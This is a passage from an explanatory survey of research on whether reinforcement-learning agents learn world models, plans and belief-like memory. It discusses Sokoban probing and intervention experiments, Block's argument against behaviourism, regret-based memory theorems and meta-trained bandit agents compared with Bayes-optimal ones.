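*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) is a good example of how to combine these tests. Its agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an eight-by-eight grid. The player cannot pull, so one bad push can make a level impossible. The agent was model-free and had no built-in planning procedure. Earlier work had found that agents of this design play well and solve more levels when given extra time before moving. Bush and colleagues wanted to know whether this behaviour came from planning or from complicated learned rules of thumb.

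They counted an agent as planning if it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence what it does. They guessed that such an agent would store its plan square by square, so they looked for two variables at each square: the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Each could also take the value "never". Because both variables describe future moves, the researchers could only label them after watching the rest of the episode.

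Bush and colleagues deliberately kept the probes small, because a Sokoban board shows everything needed to solve the level and a powerful enough probe could compute the solution itself. Each probe had 160 adjustable weights and took as input only the 32 numbers that one layer of the network held for a single square. They trained the probes on 3,000 episodes, tested them on 1,000 episodes from a separate set of levels, and ran the same probes on the raw contents of the board for comparison.

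The probes were scored by F1, which combines the share of a probe's predictions of a given direction that are correct with the share of real cases it finds. For the four push directions, the probes on the agent's second layer scored between 0.91 and 0.93. The probes on the raw board scored 0.31 for pushes to the right and zero for the other three directions, but 0.96 for "never". Most squares have no further pushes, so even a nearly useless probe would have had high overall accuracy. When the probes were also given the neighbouring squares, the raw-board scores rose to about 0.4, while those for the agent's second layer rose only slightly.

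The decoded plans became more accurate when the researchers made the agent wait five steps before its first move, as expected if it were still working on them. In some examples, it appeared to extend routes forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, and to replace routes that turned out to be blocked. The researchers also gave examples of plans in levels with extra boxes, or with walls that appeared and disappeared. The idea that the agent *evaluates* its plans is the weakest part of the case because it rests largely on these examples.

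The interventions are much more convincing. Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a longer one, where the agent normally took the short route. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares on the short route, and a vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. An intervention succeeded only if the agent still solved the level, using the long route. They ran 200 levels of each type with five separately trained probes, and repeated everything with random vectors of similar size. These were the average success rates:

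| Layer | Agent's route, probe vectors | Agent's route, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random vectors worked surprisingly often, so the gap between the columns is more informative than the success rate alone. That gap is only about 25 points for the box's route at the first layer. Decoding and influence also need separate tests. In the table, probes predicted pushes best from the second layer, but interventions on pushes worked best at the third.

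Bush and colleagues also tried to make the agent play better, because sending it the long way round might show only that they could make it play worse. They built 200 levels in which the obvious first push blocks a corridor that the agent will need later. The agent solved none of them without time to think and the vast majority with it. Adding the right vectors instead of giving it more time also enabled it to solve levels that it would otherwise have failed, which is hard to explain as mere disruption.

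The evidence comes from a game with no hidden information. The network's layout also matches the game's grid square for square, which probably made the plans easier to find. Bush and colleagues report similar evidence from another type of network and from a simple version of Pac-Man, but they say it is still unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. The interventions also don't show whether the agent could use its knowledge of the game for anything other than solving levels.

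### Does the intervention test assume its conclusion?

Richens and colleagues warn that evidence from interventions can be circular. When researchers alter an agent's representation of the world, they expect its behaviour to adapt consistently, as if the world itself had changed. Richens and colleagues argue that requiring this consistency amounts to assuming that the agent performs well under interventions. Richens and Everitt had earlier shown that an agent able to adapt to a large enough set of changes must have learned a causal model. On this argument, researchers who require consistency have already assumed that the agent has the model they are testing for.

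The warning is serious when researchers assume consistency from the start. Suppose a researcher shifts the cook's activity towards "slow partner" and the cook's behaviour doesn't change. If the researcher concludes that the probe found the wrong direction, and keeps trying other layers and strengths until the cook responds, no result could have counted against the model. Richens and colleagues note a similar limit on their own method, since using it to recover an agent's subjective model means assuming that the agent has one.

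The objection that an experiment assumes its conclusion has much less force when the experiment could have failed to find consistency. Bush and colleagues predicted which route the agent would take after each intervention, and the intervention might have had no effect. Some interventions did fail. In the corridor levels, changing only the planned push at the second layer worked no better than adding random vectors.

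The warning still applies to how much we conclude from a successful intervention. Richens and Everitt's result requires an agent to adapt to a large set of changes, and a few successful interventions don't show that it can. The Sokoban vectors also represent the agent's own future moves and pushes, so they show that a plan guides its actions, but not that it has a full causal model of the game. Insisting on consistency could lead to the opposite error, overlooking an accurate model because the agent plans badly with it. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that a probe might find such a model when their own procedure does not.

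### Range or process

Suppose the cook passes every behavioural test that anyone can devise. Some would say this settles whether it has the ability, because an ability just is reliable success across a wide enough range of cases. The philosopher Michael Dummett took a similar view of language. He held that if a robot behaved in all the ways essential to a speaker, we would be as justified in crediting it with implicit knowledge of a theory of meaning as we are with a human, however different its internal mechanisms were.

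Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) gives the best-known argument against the view that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says. Only a finite number of conversations can be typed in an hour, and Block imagines a large team of programmers listing every one in which the second speaker's replies are sensible. A machine searches the list for conversations that begin with the exchange so far, picks one at random, and types out its next line. It can respond sensibly to anything, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster", since the programmers thought of every reply in advance. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it.

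Block accepts that an intelligent system could work differently from us. He imagines Martians whose minds run on quite different principles and says that denying them intelligence would be chauvinism. His argument requires only that one kind of process disqualify a system from being intelligent.

Block argues that such a machine only has to be logically possible, even if it could never be built, because his opponents are making a claim about what intelligence *is*. He considers a rough estimate of $10^{15}$ meaningful sentences of 20 words, which gives $(10^{15})^{100} = 10^{1500}$ possible conversations of 100 sentences, more than the number of particles in the universe. If his opponents add that an intelligent system must avoid this combinatorial explosion, they have put a condition on its internal process and conceded his point. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply, argues that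 the machine is unintelligent because of the nature of its linguistic behaviour, not because of its internal processes.

Block's argument shows a limit of the world-model theorem. A table that listed the right first action for every bet about the igniter would contain a world model in the theorem's sense, even though it would not predict or plan anything. Someone who thinks real abilities require the right kind of process should therefore not accept the theorem as evidence that an agent has them.

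Block's table, though, would be too large for a trained agent to store. A network that handles far more situations than it could store can't be looking up its answers, so broad success is evidence about how it produces them. The more realistic worry is that the network relies on a collection of shortcuts. Block describes Joseph Weizenbaum's program, about 200 lines long, which imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words. A remark about a father produced one of its stock replies about fathers. The program fooled people in short conversations, but it rarely fooled for long anyone who set out to explore what it could do.

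Researchers disagree similarly about whether chimpanzees read minds or only behaviour, and about whether the language model GPT-4o has an underlying causal model. In practice, it seems reasonable to judge whether an agent has an ability by the range and reliability of its performance, and to use evidence about process to judge how far that ability will extend beyond the cases tested. This standard would credit Block's machine with the ability to converse, but that is tolerable because nobody can build the machine. The standard also gives those who care only about range a reason to look inside the network. If an intervention reveals that the cook judges its partner by walking pace, the next test should use a partner who walks slowly and chops fast.

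## What an agent must remember when it cannot see everything

The bets about the igniter reveal a transition probability because the cook sees everything that affects the flame. Suppose the igniter is sometimes damp, and the cook can't see whether it is. It lights on 90% of presses when dry and 30% when damp, and it is damp on half of all mornings. The first press of the day therefore lights the flame 60% of the time. A cook that bets well on that press bets just as it would in a kitchen where every press has a 60% chance of lighting the flame. An examiner would recover 0.6 in both kitchens, but where the igniter is sometimes damp, 0.6 is the average of two transition probabilities, 0.9 and 0.3.

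Longer bets would distinguish these two kitchens, because successes would cluster on dry mornings. But longer bets don't fix the proof by Richens and colleagues in general. Nayebi points out that different hidden dynamics can produce identical behaviour on every composite goal up to a given depth, so low regret on those goals no longer determines the transition probabilities.

### Enough is not the same as necessary

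A belief state would solve the cook's problem. If the first press fails, the chance that the igniter is damp rises from 50% to 87.5%, and the cook can choose its next action accordingly. Classical results guarantee that a belief state is enough, but the cook may not need one. If it has no matches and will press again regardless, knowing the probability won't change what it does.

*A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* describes an earlier result by John Wentworth that goes part of the way towards showing that an agent needs something like a belief. He proved that if a regulator has incomplete information, maximises expected utility and uses no unnecessary randomness, its action is a deterministic function of its belief state. But a function can ignore its input, so a cook that always presses again also fits this description. To show that an agent needs something like a belief, a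 theorem has to cover tasks in which different beliefs call for different actions.

### Tests, and bets on tests

Nayebi builds such tasks out of *tests*. A test $T$ is a sequence of actions together with a set of observations that count as passing. For example, the actions might be lifting the lid and tasting the soup, and the test passes if the soup tastes salty enough. After a history $h$, the test passes with probability $p_T(h)$. In a bet on the test, the agent predicts "pass" or "fail", which doesn't affect the kitchen, and then carries out the actions. It achieves its goal if the prediction is right.

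Tests concern only what the agent will observe, so Nayebi can define them without mentioning hidden states. He calls the list of pass probabilities for a set of tests the *predictive state*. A belief state determines all of these probabilities, but it is only one way of representing them.

A bound on regret limits mistakes here as it did for the igniter, but the margin is now the distance of $p_T(h)$ from one half. Let $c(\gamma)=4\gamma/(1+2\gamma)$ be the regret from always taking the wrong side at a margin of $\gamma$.

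If an agent's average regret is $\bar\delta$ and a share $s$ of its bets have margins of at least $\gamma$, then it chooses the wrong side on at most $\bar\delta/(s\,c(\gamma))$ of those bets. For example, if the average regret is 0.05 and half of the bets have margins of at least 0.3, where $c(0.3) = 0.75$, the limit is about 13%. The tests must also include both passes and failures. If they all passed, a cook could do well by always predicting "pass", without any information about the kitchen.

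Even perfect performance on these bets shows only which outcome is more likely. Nayebi proves this with a small counterexample, which could be set in a kitchen. A sealed crate contains onions with probability $r$ and carrots otherwise, and it opens at the next step whatever the cook does. If $r$ is more than one half, the cook should predict "pass" exactly when finding onions would count as a pass. That rule is the same for $r = 0.51$ and $r = 0.99$, so bets of this kind can't distinguish the two.

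To recover the probabilities, Nayebi lets the agent choose between betting on the test and entering a lottery with a known chance $\lambda$ of winning. It should bet on the test only if $p_T(h)$ is higher than $\lambda$. With ten lotteries, at 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, a perfect cook that expects onions with probability 0.7 prefers the crate to the first seven, giving an estimate of 0.7. For $K$ evenly spaced lotteries and an average regret of $\bar\delta$, Nayebi proves that the estimate $\hat p$ satisfies

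$$\text{average of }(\hat p-p)^2\ \le\ 2\bar\delta+\frac{1}{4K^2}.$$

With ten lotteries, this limits a perfect agent's typical (root-mean-square) error to 0.05. An average regret of 0.01 raises the limit to 0.15, and an average regret of 0.1 raises it to 0.45. The last limit is almost useless, because always answering 0.5 would give a typical error of only 0.29 if the true probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1. The limit is therefore informative only for agents that are very close to optimal, although the true error may be well below it.

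These estimates cover one test and one history at a time. Nayebi also shows how to recover the rule for updating predictions after each action and observation, but only if that rule is linear and involves a finite set of tests. He suggests these conditions might hold in restricted settings that researchers can reset.

### What memory must keep apart

Nayebi's memory theorem requires only the simple bets. Suppose the cook is looking at a covered pot. In one history it salted the soup ten minutes ago, and in another it didn't, but the pot looks the same in both. The agent's *memory* is whatever it retains from its history, and the past affects its choice only through memory and the current goal. If both histories leave the cook with the same memory, it must choose each bet on the taste with the same probability in both.

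Suppose the soup tastes salty enough 80% of the time if the cook salted it and 20% of the time if not. The margin is 0.3 in both cases, and a cook that remembers whether it salted the soup can win 80% of its bets. A cook that confuses the two histories wins half its bets on average, however often it predicts "salty enough", because whatever it gains after one history it loses after the other. Its regret is therefore $1-0.5/0.8 = 0.375$, which is half of $c(0.3)$.

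Generally, let $a$ be the share of cases in which memory confuses two histories that need opposite bets with margins of at least $\gamma$. A case here consists of a pair of histories with the same last observation, plus a test. Nayebi's bound on the average regret over such pairs is

$$\bar\delta\ \ge\ a\,\frac{c(\gamma)}{2}.$$

If the cook's memory confuses such histories in 20% of cases, the cook's average regret is at least $0.2\times 0.375 = 0.075$. Conversely, a cook with an average regret of 0.03 can confuse them in at most 8% of cases.

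Confusing two histories causes much less regret when the bets are close to even. If the soup were salty enough 55% of the time after one history and 45% after the other, always confusing them would lead to a regret of only about 0.09. When the same bet is best after both histories, the bound doesn't require memory to distinguish them.

Nayebi describes the required memory as "belief-like", which is true only in a limited sense. The theorem requires the memory to make enough distinctions but sets no upper limit. A complete recording of everything the cook has seen would qualify, because it would never confuse two histories, but a recording is not a belief about salt. Nayebi narrows the possibilities by assuming that the agent's memory makes only the distinctions that the clear bets require. Any two such agents whose regret approaches zero must then have memories that are identical except for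 how their states are labelled. However, there is no obvious reason to expect trained networks to meet this assumption.

### One place, two right answers

*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for agents that earn ordinary rewards and may never place an explicit bet. The agent sees the current state but not which of several hidden conditions holds for the episode. The hidden condition could be whether a partner is fast or slow, for example. The theorem concerns a state that any near-optimal policy is likely to reach under two of the conditions, and where every good action under one condition is bad under the other.

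Let $\varepsilon$ be the most by which the agent's expected total reward falls short of the best possible in either condition. Let $\rho$ be the minimum chance that a near-optimal policy reaches the state, $g$ the minimum cost of a wrong action there, and $\beta^t$ the factor by which rewards are discounted by the time $t$ that the agent arrives. Then the agent chooses a wrong action in that state at most a fraction

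$$\eta=\frac{\varepsilon}{\rho\,\beta^{t}g}$$

of the time. If all near-optimal policies reach the state, discounting is negligible and a wrong action costs 1, then a shortfall of 0.1 gives $\eta = 0.1$.

With $\eta = 0.1$ in each condition, the agent takes one of the first condition's good actions at least 90% of the time in the first condition and at most 10% of the time in the second. Its state and goal are the same both times, so the gap must come from a difference in memory. Yamin and colleagues measure that difference by the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between two distributions' probabilities for the same event. They prove that the distance between the agent's memory distributions in the two conditions is at least $1-\eta-\eta'$, where $\eta'$ is the value for the second condition, so here it is at least 0.8. If the two conditions were equally common, someone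 who knew both distributions and saw only the agent's memory at that point could identify the condition at least 90% of the time.

The theorem applies to any way of turning history into memory and doesn't assume that the agent updates its beliefs correctly. Unlike a successful probe, it also guarantees that the information affects behaviour, because the difference in memory produces the difference in action.

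Yamin and colleagues illustrated the result with ForkWorld, a grid in which a corridor leads to a fork with an upper and a lower arm. The goal specifies which end to reach. A hidden condition determines whether the controls for up and down work normally or are swapped. They trained each type of agent eight times, for 5,000 episodes each. They then trained a linear probe to identify the hidden condition from the agent's internal activity at the fork, and a small neural network, the decoder, to predict the next position from that activity and the chosen action.

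| Agent | Success rate | Probe accuracy, first visit | Probe accuracy, later visits | Decoder error at fork | Error without the agent's activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Sees its last three steps | 0.88 | 0.48 | 0.97 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| Recurrent, sees states | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.97 | 0.17 | 0.46 |
| Recurrent, sees states and actions | 0.78 | 0.48 | 1.00 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
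| No memory, knows the condition | 1.00 | – | – | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Recurrent, knows the condition | 0.78 | – | – | 0.00 | 0.52 |

Memory made a large difference, but partly because the memoryless agent learned so badly. Committing to either arm would have given it a success rate of 0.5. Instead it often dithered at the fork or went back into the corridor, which Yamin and colleagues attribute to contradictory training signals. They say their theorem predicts this, but it implies only that such an agent can't be near-optimal, not that it will do worse than guessing. Even the recurrent agent that knew the condition scored only 0.78, so the other recurrent agents probably fell short because they were hard to train rather than because they couldn't work out the condition.

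On its first visit to the fork, an agent has no information about the condition, because nothing in the corridor depends on it. It has to try an arm and see which way it moves. The theorem requires the agent's shortfall, compared with a policy suited to the actual condition, to be less than half the loss from a wrong action. No agent in ForkWorld can meet this requirement, because any first guess, randomised or not, falls short by at least half that loss in one of the two conditions. The experiment is therefore a good illustration of why memory matters, but not a strict test of the theorem.

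The probe results also don't show that training created the separation, because there is no comparison with untrained networks. The agent that sees its last three steps receives the evidence directly as input. The success rates are better evidence that the agents used what they had seen.

The decoder relates to a second theorem, under which memory also supports a model of what each action does in the current situation. The theorem assumes the memory is good enough to estimate the value of additional goals, each testing a one-step prediction. Near-optimal reward doesn't guarantee a memory that good. The results fit the theorem only loosely. The recurrent agent with the perfect probe score on later visits still had a decoder error of 0.28, although some of the error may come from first visits, when the outcome is unpredictable.

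### Two other routes to a model

Cifuentes shows that an examiner can recover transition probabilities even when the agent cannot see the state. His bound for randomised agents still holds because he defines the goals in terms of the true state. If the igniter can both dry out and become damp again, the examiner can offer separate bets on presses when it is dry and presses when it is damp, and so recover a probability for each instead of a combined 0.6.

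The goals have no deadline, so after placing its bet, a blindfolded cook can move at random until it has pressed the igniter enough times in the right condition, and doing so is optimal. The cook needs to know the probability when it chooses a side, but it can ignore every observation after that and may win without knowing it. So under this theorem the cook needs knowledge of the kitchen but no memory of the current episode. The theorem would matter for an agent whose designers can see the hidden state and reward the agent based on it.

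Cifuentes acknowledges that the result is counterintuitive and depends on the choice of goals. If all states look the same and the goals concern only observations, the best policy doesn't depend on the transition probabilities, so nobody can recover them from it. He also suggests that the result might fail if the agent had to achieve its goals quickly.

In *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, Goyal and Yadav recover a model of the observations instead. (A POMDP is a decision problem with a hidden state.) They assume that the examiner can restart the environment, recreate a history and question the agent again from the same point. They show that any agent acting optimally across a wide enough range of goals has, at least implicitly, a model that predicts what it will observe. Zhu defines such a model as the probability of the next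 observation given the history and the current action. For the igniter, the model would give a 0.6 probability of success on the first press and 0.375 on a second press after a failure, and it need not represent dampness.

Recreating an exact history can take an enormous number of restarts. A given sequence of 20 observations, each with two equally likely outcomes, comes up about once in a million attempts. Goyal and Yadav therefore also accept histories that lead to approximately the same belief state, which adds a small, bounded error but exponentially reduces the number of samples needed. Their method suits simulators much better than physical settings such as a kitchen. It also assumes optimal agents, whereas Nayebi's results allow for some regret.

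### How much of a belief the agent needs

*Hilbert States for Decision-Making under Partial Observability* (Meng, Austin and Achim, 2026) shows that an agent loses nothing from hidden information as long as one action is best in every hidden state that remains possible. When the best actions conflict, some loss is unavoidable even with perfect beliefs. If one group of hidden states has probability $p_1$ and a wrong action there causes a loss of at least $\Delta_1$, and another group with a different best action has $p_2$ and $\Delta_2$, then every policy has an expected loss of at least the smaller of $p_1\Delta_1$ and $p_2\Delta_2$.

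Suppose there is a 70% chance that the soup still needs salt. The penalty is 2 for leaving it bland and 10 for salting it twice. The expected penalty is $0.7\times 2 = 1.4$ if the cook does nothing and $0.3\times 10 = 3$ if it adds salt, so it should do nothing even though the soup probably needs salt. Adding salt is better only if the probability is above $10/12$, or about 83%. For this decision, the cook only needs to remember whether the probability is above or below that threshold.

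Other stakes would move that threshold. A cook that serves both forgiving and fussy guests needs to distinguish probabilities more finely, and Nayebi's lotteries are the extreme case, with thresholds across the whole range. So how much probability information an agent needs to act competently depends on how varied its decisions are. Ordinary choices with different stakes can play a similar role to the lotteries, which may look artificial.

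A wide range of goals doesn't always require a detailed belief, however. Meng and colleagues consider an agent that chooses between two actions and wants an object to end up as close as possible to a target $g$ on a flat surface. In a kitchen, the cook might push a plate along the counter gently or firmly without knowing how slippery the counter is. If the cost is the squared distance from the target, the difference in expected cost between the two actions is

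$$\Delta_g(h)=\kappa(h)-2\,g\cdot d(h),$$

where $d(h)$ is the difference between the average landing points and $\kappa(h)$ is the difference between the average squared distances from the origin. Since $d(h)$ has two coordinates, three numbers are enough to choose the better push for every possible target. The cook doesn't need to reconstruct how slippery the counter is, or even store the probability that it is wet.

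The agent also doesn't need to update probabilities by Bayes's rule. In ForkWorld, the agent that saw its last three steps did best among those that didn't know the condition, and those steps were its only memory. It just needed to respond differently after pressing up and moving up than after pressing up and moving down.

The necessary information can be outside the agent. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, note that researchers in artificial life have built many systems that perform tasks apparently without a model. The memory theorem allows for this because it compares only histories that end in the same observation. If the cook always leaves the spoon on the lid after salting the soup, the pot looks different in the two histories, so the cook doesn't have to remember anything.

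## How reward training produces reasoning under uncertainty

The memory theorems describe agents that already perform well, so they don't show how training on reward could produce a suitable memory, or whether an agent with one weighs evidence as a careful reasoner would. The main explanation concerns agents that train on many versions of a task, where some hidden detail changes between episodes. Researchers call this *meta-training* because the agent has something new to learn in every episode, and training makes it better at that learning.

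Suppose the task is a slot machine with two arms, known as a *bandit* problem. Arm A pays 1 on 60% of pulls in every episode. Arm B also pays 1 or nothing, but before each episode the designers pick its chance of paying at random, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely, and never show it to the agent.

Over all episodes, B pays on half of first pulls. Among the episodes in which the first pull paid, generous arms are more common, so B pays on two thirds of second pulls. Among those in which the first pull failed, it pays on one third. Bayes's rule gives the same figures to someone who starts with a uniform prior, but the agent doesn't need the rule. It only has to learn how much reward each action $a$ brings on average after each history $h$. If $\theta$ is the hidden detail and $r_\theta(a)$ is the average reward of $a$ given that detail, this is

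$$\sum_\theta P(\theta\mid h)\, r_\theta(a).$$

The training distribution acts as the prior because it determines how often each value of $\theta$ lies behind a given history.

No agent could learn these averages separately for every history. If both arms are unknown, each pull has four possible results (either arm, paying or not), so there are about a trillion possible histories of 20 pulls. But the order of the results doesn't matter, and there are only 1,771 possible combinations of success and failure counts for the two arms. An agent that keeps these counts in memory can apply what it learned from one history to every other history with the same counts. Training adjusts the network's weights slowly, over a very large number of episodes. Afterwards the weights stay fixed, and the agent learns about a new arm within a few pulls by changing only its memory.

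### When information is worth its cost

With three pulls left, always choosing A earns 1.80 on average. Trying B first costs 0.10, because B pays half the time on its first pull and A pays 60% of the time. If B fails, the agent returns to A and has gained nothing. If B pays, the agent should pull it again, keep it for the last pull if it pays twice, and otherwise return to A. The last two pulls are then worth

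$$\tfrac23+\tfrac23\cdot\tfrac34+\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac35\approx 1.37$$

instead of 1.20. This gain of 0.17 comes only half the time, so the information is worth about 0.08, less than it costs. With four pulls left, the agent has longer to profit from a good arm, and the balance tips:

| Pulls left | Cost of trying B | Value of the information | A throughout | B first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 1.80 | 1.78 |
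| 4 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 2.40 | 2.43 |

The agent does not need a separate reward for curiosity. Trying B lowers its expected reward on the first pull, and training favours it only if the later pulls more than make up for that loss. The agent therefore has to learn when information is worth that loss. It may not learn this precisely, because the advantage of trying B with four pulls left is only 0.03 per episode, while luck alone typically changes an episode's total by about 1. Detecting the difference reliably would take thousands of episodes.

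Good behaviour in such a small problem is also weak evidence of reasoning. With four pulls left, the best policy is to pull B until it first fails and then pull A for the rest of the episode, which requires no probabilities. With five pulls left, this rule is no longer optimal, because if B gives a reward three times and then fails, its chance of giving a reward on the next pull is still two thirds, so the agent should stay with it. Longer episodes are a better test because simple rules lose more reward in them.

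The example also shows what happens outside the training distribution. Suppose that, after training, every unknown arm pays only 30% of the time. With four pulls left, the agent will still try B, and will earn about 2.0 per episode instead of 2.4. An ideal Bayesian with a uniform prior would do the same. If memory resets after each episode, as it usually does in these experiments, the agent will never discover that unknown arms have become worse.

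### Trained agents beside the ideal Bayesian

Earlier theorists had argued that agents which fully optimise a meta-training objective are Bayes-optimal, meaning that no agent with the same prior and evidence could get more reward on average. They had also claimed that these agents' memories carry out Bayesian updates. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested both claims on 14 tasks. Ten tasks trained networks to predict the next observation, so they provide little evidence about goal-trained agents. The other four were two-armed bandits with 20 pulls per episode, and reward was the only training signal. In two of them each pull gave a reward of 1 or 0, and in the other two the rewards followed a bell curve.

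The researchers trained ten agents on each task and compared them with an agent that followed the known Bayesian solution. Over 500 episodes, the trained agents received almost exactly as much reward. Several policies can be optimal in a bandit task, so the comparison counted only differences that reduced reward. The trained agents therefore explored about as effectively as the ideal one, but they may not have pulled the same arms. They met new arms in every episode, so they can't have memorised them, though the arms always came from the training distribution. The agents also coped with episodes of 30 pulls.

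To compare the agents internally, Mikulik and colleagues gave both the same sequence of pulls and payouts, then trained a small neural network to translate one agent's memory into the other's. A good translation had to be close to the second agent's real memory and make that agent act as the first would have. Translating from the trained agent to the Bayesian one worked well by both measures, but the trained agent often didn't act correctly on memory translated from the Bayesian one.

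Mikulik and colleagues suspect that the trained agents kept distinctions a Bayesian agent would drop. A Bayesian agent's memory is the same after a coin lands heads, tails, heads as after tails, heads, heads, because only the counts matter. A trained network may store these sequences differently, since nothing in its training encourages the most compact memory.

The evidence about internal states is much weaker than the evidence about behaviour. In the bandit tasks, the translated memories were often no closer to the real ones after training than before it, probably because even an untrained recurrent network retains much of its history, and the translator, with three hidden layers, was powerful enough to work out the counts from it. The test closest to a causal intervention was putting the Bayesian agent's memory into the trained network, which worked less well than the reverse. This result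 is also hard to interpret, because the researchers translated only the main directions of variation in the network's memory and set the rest to average values.

Mikulik and colleagues also replaced the recurrent memory with a window showing only the most recent steps. Short windows severely reduced performance. In some prediction tasks, a window as long as the episode almost completely restored it, but in other tasks performance levelled off below that of the recurrent agents. This suggests that a network can have all the evidence available and still fail to learn how to combine it.

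### Which beliefs survive training

Bandit problems are unusually simple because pulling an arm doesn't change anything else. *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments* (Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst, 2022) studied agents that had to navigate. In the T-Maze, the first observation indicates whether a treasure lies up or down at the far end of a long corridor, and the agent has to remember this until it gets there. In Mountain Hike, the agent tries to reach a summit but observes only a noisy measurement of its altitude. A harder version also hides which way the agent is facing.

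The agents used five types of recurrent network and learned to estimate the total future reward of each action. The researchers separately calculated the correct belief state, except in Mountain Hike, where they approximated it with a large sample of possible states. They then estimated the *mutual information* between this belief and the network's memory. Mutual information is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, measured in bits. One bit is enough to answer a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely.

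In every environment, agents whose memories carried more information about the belief tended to earn more reward. The rank correlation uses only the order of the results:

| Environment | Linear correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| T-Maze, length 50 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| T-Maze, length 100 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| T-Maze, length 50, with random moves | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Mountain Hike | 0.59 | 0.30 |
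| Mountain Hike, direction hidden | 0.60 | 0.62 |

Reward and belief information both rose during training, so they could be correlated even if neither depended on the other. Network types that learned slowly, such as the LSTM in the T-Maze, also gained belief information slowly, which is stronger evidence of a link.

In the ordinary T-Maze, though, the agent has nothing to be uncertain about after the first observation. The maze of length 50 has 51 positions and two layouts, so the belief contains at most $\log_2 102 \approx 6.67$ bits. The best agents reached about 6.5 bits, and none with less than 5 earned the maximum reward. Only one of those bits concerns the treasure's location, and the rest concern the agent's position in the corridor. The agents probably tracked their position because they were estimating future reward, which counts for less the further away it is. Lambrechts and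 colleagues note that estimating value generally takes more information than acting well. The maze with random moves and Mountain Hike are better evidence about uncertainty, because the agent can't be sure where it is in either.

The most convincing experiment added variables that drifted at random and had nothing to do with reward. The agents received noisy observations of them. During training, the agents' memory came to contain more information about the relevant part of the belief and less about the irrelevant part. The loss is hard to explain if the network merely stores whatever it receives. In the T-Maze, the change continued long after the agents had reached the best policy. However, with four irrelevant variables, the memory still contained more bits about them than about the maze, because there was much more to know about them.

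Reward training teaches an agent to keep track of uncertainty only about things that affect its reward. An agent rewarded only for making soup would gradually stop keeping track of how much washing-up liquid is left, so its memory would be of little help if someone then asked it to do the dishes. This limits how well such an agent could do on a new goal.

Lambrechts and colleagues also measured belief information when the agents took more random actions than their policies called for. The information increased during training even when every action was random, but the more random the actions, the less there was. They didn't alter the agents' memories to see whether behaviour changed, so the evidence that agents use this information is only correlational. High mutual information also doesn't mean that the memory has a separate signal for confidence. *Belief-State RWKV for Reinforcement Learning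 under Partial Observability* (2026) proposes building one in by dividing a recurrent network's state into an estimate and a measure of uncertainty, and giving the policy both. But training on reward alone does little to make that measure accurate where it doesn't affect the agent's reward.

### Known odds and unknown odds

A Bayes-optimal agent is *risk-neutral*, maximizing only average reward, and *ambiguity-neutral*, treating unknown odds as if it knew them. Suppose one box certainly pays nothing, while another contains ten blue marbles of unknown value. An agent whose prior makes a blue marble equally likely to be worth −1, 0 or 1 has no preference between the boxes. Many people would avoid the blue marbles. In Daniel Ellsberg's experiments, people preferred the box with known contents even after the experimenter swapped the rewards for two colours, a pattern of choices that no single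 prior can explain.

Economists disagree about whether this aversion is a mistake. Some think it irrational to be unable to settle on a prior, while others think it unreasonable to act confidently on an entirely made-up one. Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues (2022) lean towards the second view in *Beyond Bayes-optimality*, at least where safety matters, and ask how training could produce agents that are sensitive to risk and ambiguity.

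For risk, they made the training environment respond to the agent's own estimates of value. If an outcome $o$ normally has probability $T(o)$ and the agent values it at $V(o)$, training draws it with probability proportional to $T(o)\,e^{\beta V(o)}$. For small $\beta$, the agent learns to value an action at roughly

$$\text{average value}+\beta\times\text{variance}.$$

Suppose a box holds five green marbles worth 1 and five red ones worth −1. With $\beta=-1$, an agent that values the marbles correctly would draw red 88% of the time in training instead of 50%. It learns to avoid boxes with variable rewards, and continues to do so when the draws are fair. In a sense, the agent still maximises average reward, but for the rigged draws it was trained on. When the training draws were fair ($\beta=0$), the trained agents were close to risk-neutral but not exactly so, which the researchers attributed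 to imperfections in training.

Handling ambiguity required an extra mechanism. Grau-Moya and colleagues first trained an ensemble of 20 agents on boxes of red, white and green marbles. The agents agreed about those colours but differed in how they responded to colours they had never seen. The researchers then trained another agent to choose between boxes using only the average and spread of the ensemble's value estimates. Its training included blue marbles, which were new to the ensemble. The researchers tested it with yellow marbles, which were new to both the ensemble and this agent.

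The more yellow marbles a box contained, the more the ensemble disagreed about it. The final agent avoided boxes with yellow marbles if blue marbles had been bad in training, and preferred those boxes if blue marbles had been good. A similar agent in a small grid world collected more or fewer unfamiliar grey marbles depending on its earlier experience with blue ones, while still collecting green marbles and avoiding red ones.

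These agents were trained only on reward, so they meet the definition of goal-trained. They also pass a demanding version of the first test, since the colours were completely new. But the designers gave the agent a way to detect novelty and arranged for it to learn how to respond. It learned either that unfamiliar things are bad or that they are good, and either lesson could be wrong about the next unfamiliar thing. The disagreement within the ensemble also suggests that a single agent gives a yellow marble a definite value that depends partly on the agent's random starting weights, with nothing to mark that value as a guess.

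### Exploring a larger world

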